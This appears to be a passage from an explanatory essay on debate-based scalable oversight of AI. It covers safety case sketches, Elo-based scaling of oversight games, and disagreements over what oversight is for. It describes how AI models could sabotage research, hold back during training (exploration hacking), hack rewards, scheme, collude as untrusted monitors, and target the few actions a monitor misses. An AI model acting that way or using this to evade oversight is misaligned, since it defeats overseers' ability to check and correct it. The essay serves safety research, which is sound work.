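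Debate gives a model another way to find the judge's errors, because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers a human judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions people normally encounter. Debaters who learn to steer towards the questions the judge gets wrong could make the judge wrong in nearly every debate.

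The proposed remedy is to let the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to a share ε of questions. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited ability, the other side can win only with an argument that holds up despite that many errors. But someone has to choose ε, and a commenter asked how to check the choice by experiment when the right answers are unknown. One suggestion in reply was to pay for more careful human answers, which would give some idea of the error rate. Another option was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, but this sets the margin by what keeps the protocol useful rather than by what is safe.

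### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what one would need if it relied on debate training. In their scenario, a slightly superhuman agent does AI research for the company that built it. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faked results. The argument makes four claims:

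1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Beating a baseline mainly supports the second claim, and only weakly. It shows that a judge did better with certain debaters than without them, but the claim requires that no dishonest strategy, including those no debater has tried, would earn more reward than honesty.

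Buhl and colleagues hope to support the second claim by proving that debate gives nearly the same answers as a hypothetical process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each line of debate. This process would take far too much computation to run. For debate to match its answers, making false arguments whose flaws neither debater can find in a reasonable time must not be a winning strategy. The answers must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the judge's probabilities do not reverse them.

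Even a perfect proof would only show that debate matches the resource-intensive process, which is no more reliable than the human judgements it uses. Buhl and colleagues therefore also need a limit on people's systematic errors. They suggest measuring these errors in fields such as mathematics, but note that the results may not carry over to other fields and that nobody knows how low the limit should be.

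The first claim fails if a model holds back during training. A debater might know a counterargument that exposes a flaw but never use it, so training cannot reward it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Accuracy would level off just as it does when a model has nothing left to learn, so a plateau like the one in Google DeepMind's runs cannot establish the claim. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

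The proposal for the third claim is to keep debating the model's actions and retraining it while it is in use. This works only if a few mistakes between updates are tolerable, which is part of the fourth claim.

Whether an error rate is safe depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage takes and how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad on average, and the errors are independent. We should expect 10 bad actions. If sabotage takes at least 25, the chance of it is below 1 in 10,000. If it takes only 5, the chance is about 97%. If instead every action is bad in one run out of 100 and none are bad in the others, the average is still 1%, but that one run contains 1,000 bad actions.

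As an extra check, the company uses the final paper only if it passes several separate debates. Suppose each debate wrongly passes 10% of false papers. If those errors are random, only 0.1% of false papers pass three debates. But if 10% of false papers contain a flaw that always fools the judge, the same 10% pass all three.

Even correct verdicts may not be enough. Many tasks have more than one acceptable solution, and UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a misaligned model could choose the correct solutions that help it later, such as working code that leaves an opening for an attack. Correct findings can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but share a mistaken assumption. Anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, and existing protocols have no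 good way to account for this dependence.

Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. It also covers only settings where a disaster would require many errors.

### When the gap between judge and model widens

People want oversight for models more capable than today's, so a protocol's benefit also has to last as the capability gap between debaters and judge grows. A gain of 10 points now is of little use if it falls to 2 with the next generation of models. To test this, researchers can strengthen the debaters, which helped judges in Khan and colleagues' story experiments, or weaken the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in one of their 2026 training runs.

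Engels and colleagues tried to measure the trend across many models. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. After playing the models against each other, the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, E_G for its play as Guard and E_H for its play as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

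p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues find it promising that stronger debaters did not get better at beating the judge, but in their fitted model, stronger debaters do not help the judge either. The ratings also come only from debates, so they cannot show how much of a strong judge's success came from already knowing the answers.

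They next considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success for debate. Their estimates for three other games (finding a hidden enemy, spotting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated escape) range from 9.4% to 13.5%.

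Debate's figure is the highest but probably the least impressive. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, so Debate's figure is less than two percentage points above chance, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

Engels and colleagues also show how small risks add up. If each round of oversight fails with probability p and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per round, that chance falls to one half after 69 rounds. Halving the risk would be an excellent result against a baseline, but it would only extend the 69 rounds to about 138.

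The size of the gap can also change which protocol works best. Jiang and colleagues paired three judge models with the same two advisers and compared debate with their collaborative method, in which the advisers may change their minds. The table shows the collaborative method's lead over debate.

| Judge, ranked by unaided accuracy | Lead over debate |
|---|---|
| Weakest | +6.3 points |
| Middle and strongest | −3.7 and −2.8 points |

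The results suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to check an answer the advisers agree on than to settle a disagreement between them, while a stronger judge can learn from the disagreement. But with only one pair of advisers and 367 questions, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

The collaborative method may also suit weak judges because it hardly uses the judge. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge that accepts almost every answer does not get worse as the gap widens, but it offers little protection when both advisers agree on a wrong answer.

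Averaged over both pairs of advisers, the method also beat showing the judge the two advisers' separate arguments (62.1% against 57.0%). But one adviser in each pair was right on about 65% of these disputed questions. Someone who knew which adviser was better could have done slightly better than any of the protocols by always taking that adviser's answer.

### What oversight is for

How reliable a protocol has to be also depends on what people want from it, and researchers disagree on that. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wanted debate to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack", according to a reply from him that Zach Stein-Perlman posted on the AI Alignment Forum. Shah hoped this would reduce reward hacking and probably also scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own.

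Another commenter thought the most important benefit was more useful models, since a model that exploits a flawed reward does worse at the work people want from it. They doubted that such exploitation would cause a catastrophe without warning, because developers would first see milder harm from earlier models. Bad rewards might also make scheming more likely, but the commenter did not expect the effect to be overwhelming.

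Shah was also less worried about a model exploiting its reward, but thought the effect on scheming could be large. He linked usefulness to safety, because if better training lets a smaller model do the same work, developers can use the smaller one, which he expects to be less likely to scheme.

Each purpose implies a different standard.

| Purpose | What the protocol has to achieve | Example of a failure |
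|---|---|---|
| More useful models | Better work than other training methods produce at the same cost | Debate helps, but spending the same money on expert labels helps more |
| Less reward hacking | Right answers keep earning more than any wrong ones the model can find | The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls |
| Less scheming | The model also behaves well when no judge is checking | The model is accurate in training and harmful in use |

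If the goal is a useful model, a protocol only has to produce a better one than the affordable alternatives would, even if it gives 10,000 wrong verdicts. Preventing reward hacking requires more reliability, because a single flaw that the model can learn to exploit may undo the training. Accuracy cannot show whether a model is scheming, because a scheming model could give right answers throughout training simply to earn the reward.

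Shah also suggested using trained debaters to examine suspicious actions after deployment. The other commenter replied that this relies on an untrusted monitor, which might collude with the model it is watching. The commenter added that real dangerous actions are rare, so researchers would have to invent some to train the monitor on, and would already know the right labels without a debate. Shah answered that some invented actions might be harmless, and debate could correct those labels.

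Average accuracy is not very informative for this use. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous actions will almost certainly stop a model that picks one at random, but a model that knows which 1% the monitor misses can succeed on its first attempt.
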